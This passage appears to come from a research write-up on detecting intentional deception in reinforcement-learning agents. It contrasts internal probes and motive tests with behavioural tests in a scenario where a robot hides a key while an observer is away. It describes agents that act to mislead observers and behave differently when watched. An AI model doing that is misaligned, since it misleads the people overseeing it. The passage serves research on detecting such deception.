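If the frozen policy responds but guaranteeing the error changes nothing, the robot may be tracking the observer's belief for some other purpose. It may also have several reasons to move the key, like the third robot in the earlier example.

The experimenter should run the whole procedure on at least ten Dreamer and ten MuZero agents and report the results for all of them, because agents with the same design and reward could end up in different rows of the table.

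### Comparing it with a behavioural test

A behavioural version would use the same episodes without any probes or edits. The experimenter would vary what the observer can see, and would record when the robot moves the key. If the robot moved the key only when the observer was away and had a correct belief about where it was, and left it alone when the camera was on, that would be good evidence that the robot's choices depend on what the observer will believe.

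The behavioural test takes fewer resources and tests the original agent instead of a retrained copy. It also doesn't depend on how the agent stores its estimate of the observer's belief. If the probes fail but the robot responds correctly to every new way of informing the observer, only the behavioural test reveals that the robot is sensitive to what the observer knows. The test can also expose a habit directly, as when a robot keeps moving the key while the observer watches, like the dog that keeps whining at a sceptical owner.

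Behaviour is less informative when the best action never changes, as with the signaller in the war game. A probe could recover the signaller's prediction of the target's belief, and the motive test could show whether the signaller defends because of that prediction.

Failed attempts to deceive are another case where the experimenter may need to look inside the agent. The robot that overlooked the window expected to fool an observer who was watching. Another robot might know that the observer is watching and move the key anyway, since trained policies still choose some actions at random. Both robots do the same thing, and neither misleads anyone. Many repetitions would show how a robot usually behaves, but not what it expected this time. The probes should give a predicted error of 1 for the first robot and 0 for the second.

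A failed attempt to deceive can also leave the observer without a false belief. Suppose the robot tries to move the key from the red box to the blue one, but the key slips from its gripper and falls back into the red box without the robot noticing. The observer returns, looks in the red box and finds the key. A measure based on the observer's mistakes would miss the attempt. But under Ward and colleagues' definition, intention does not depend on success. If the probes show that the robot expected the observer to be wrong, the experimenter can run the motive test from the latent state in which the robot chose to move the key, to find out whether it was trying to deceive the observer.
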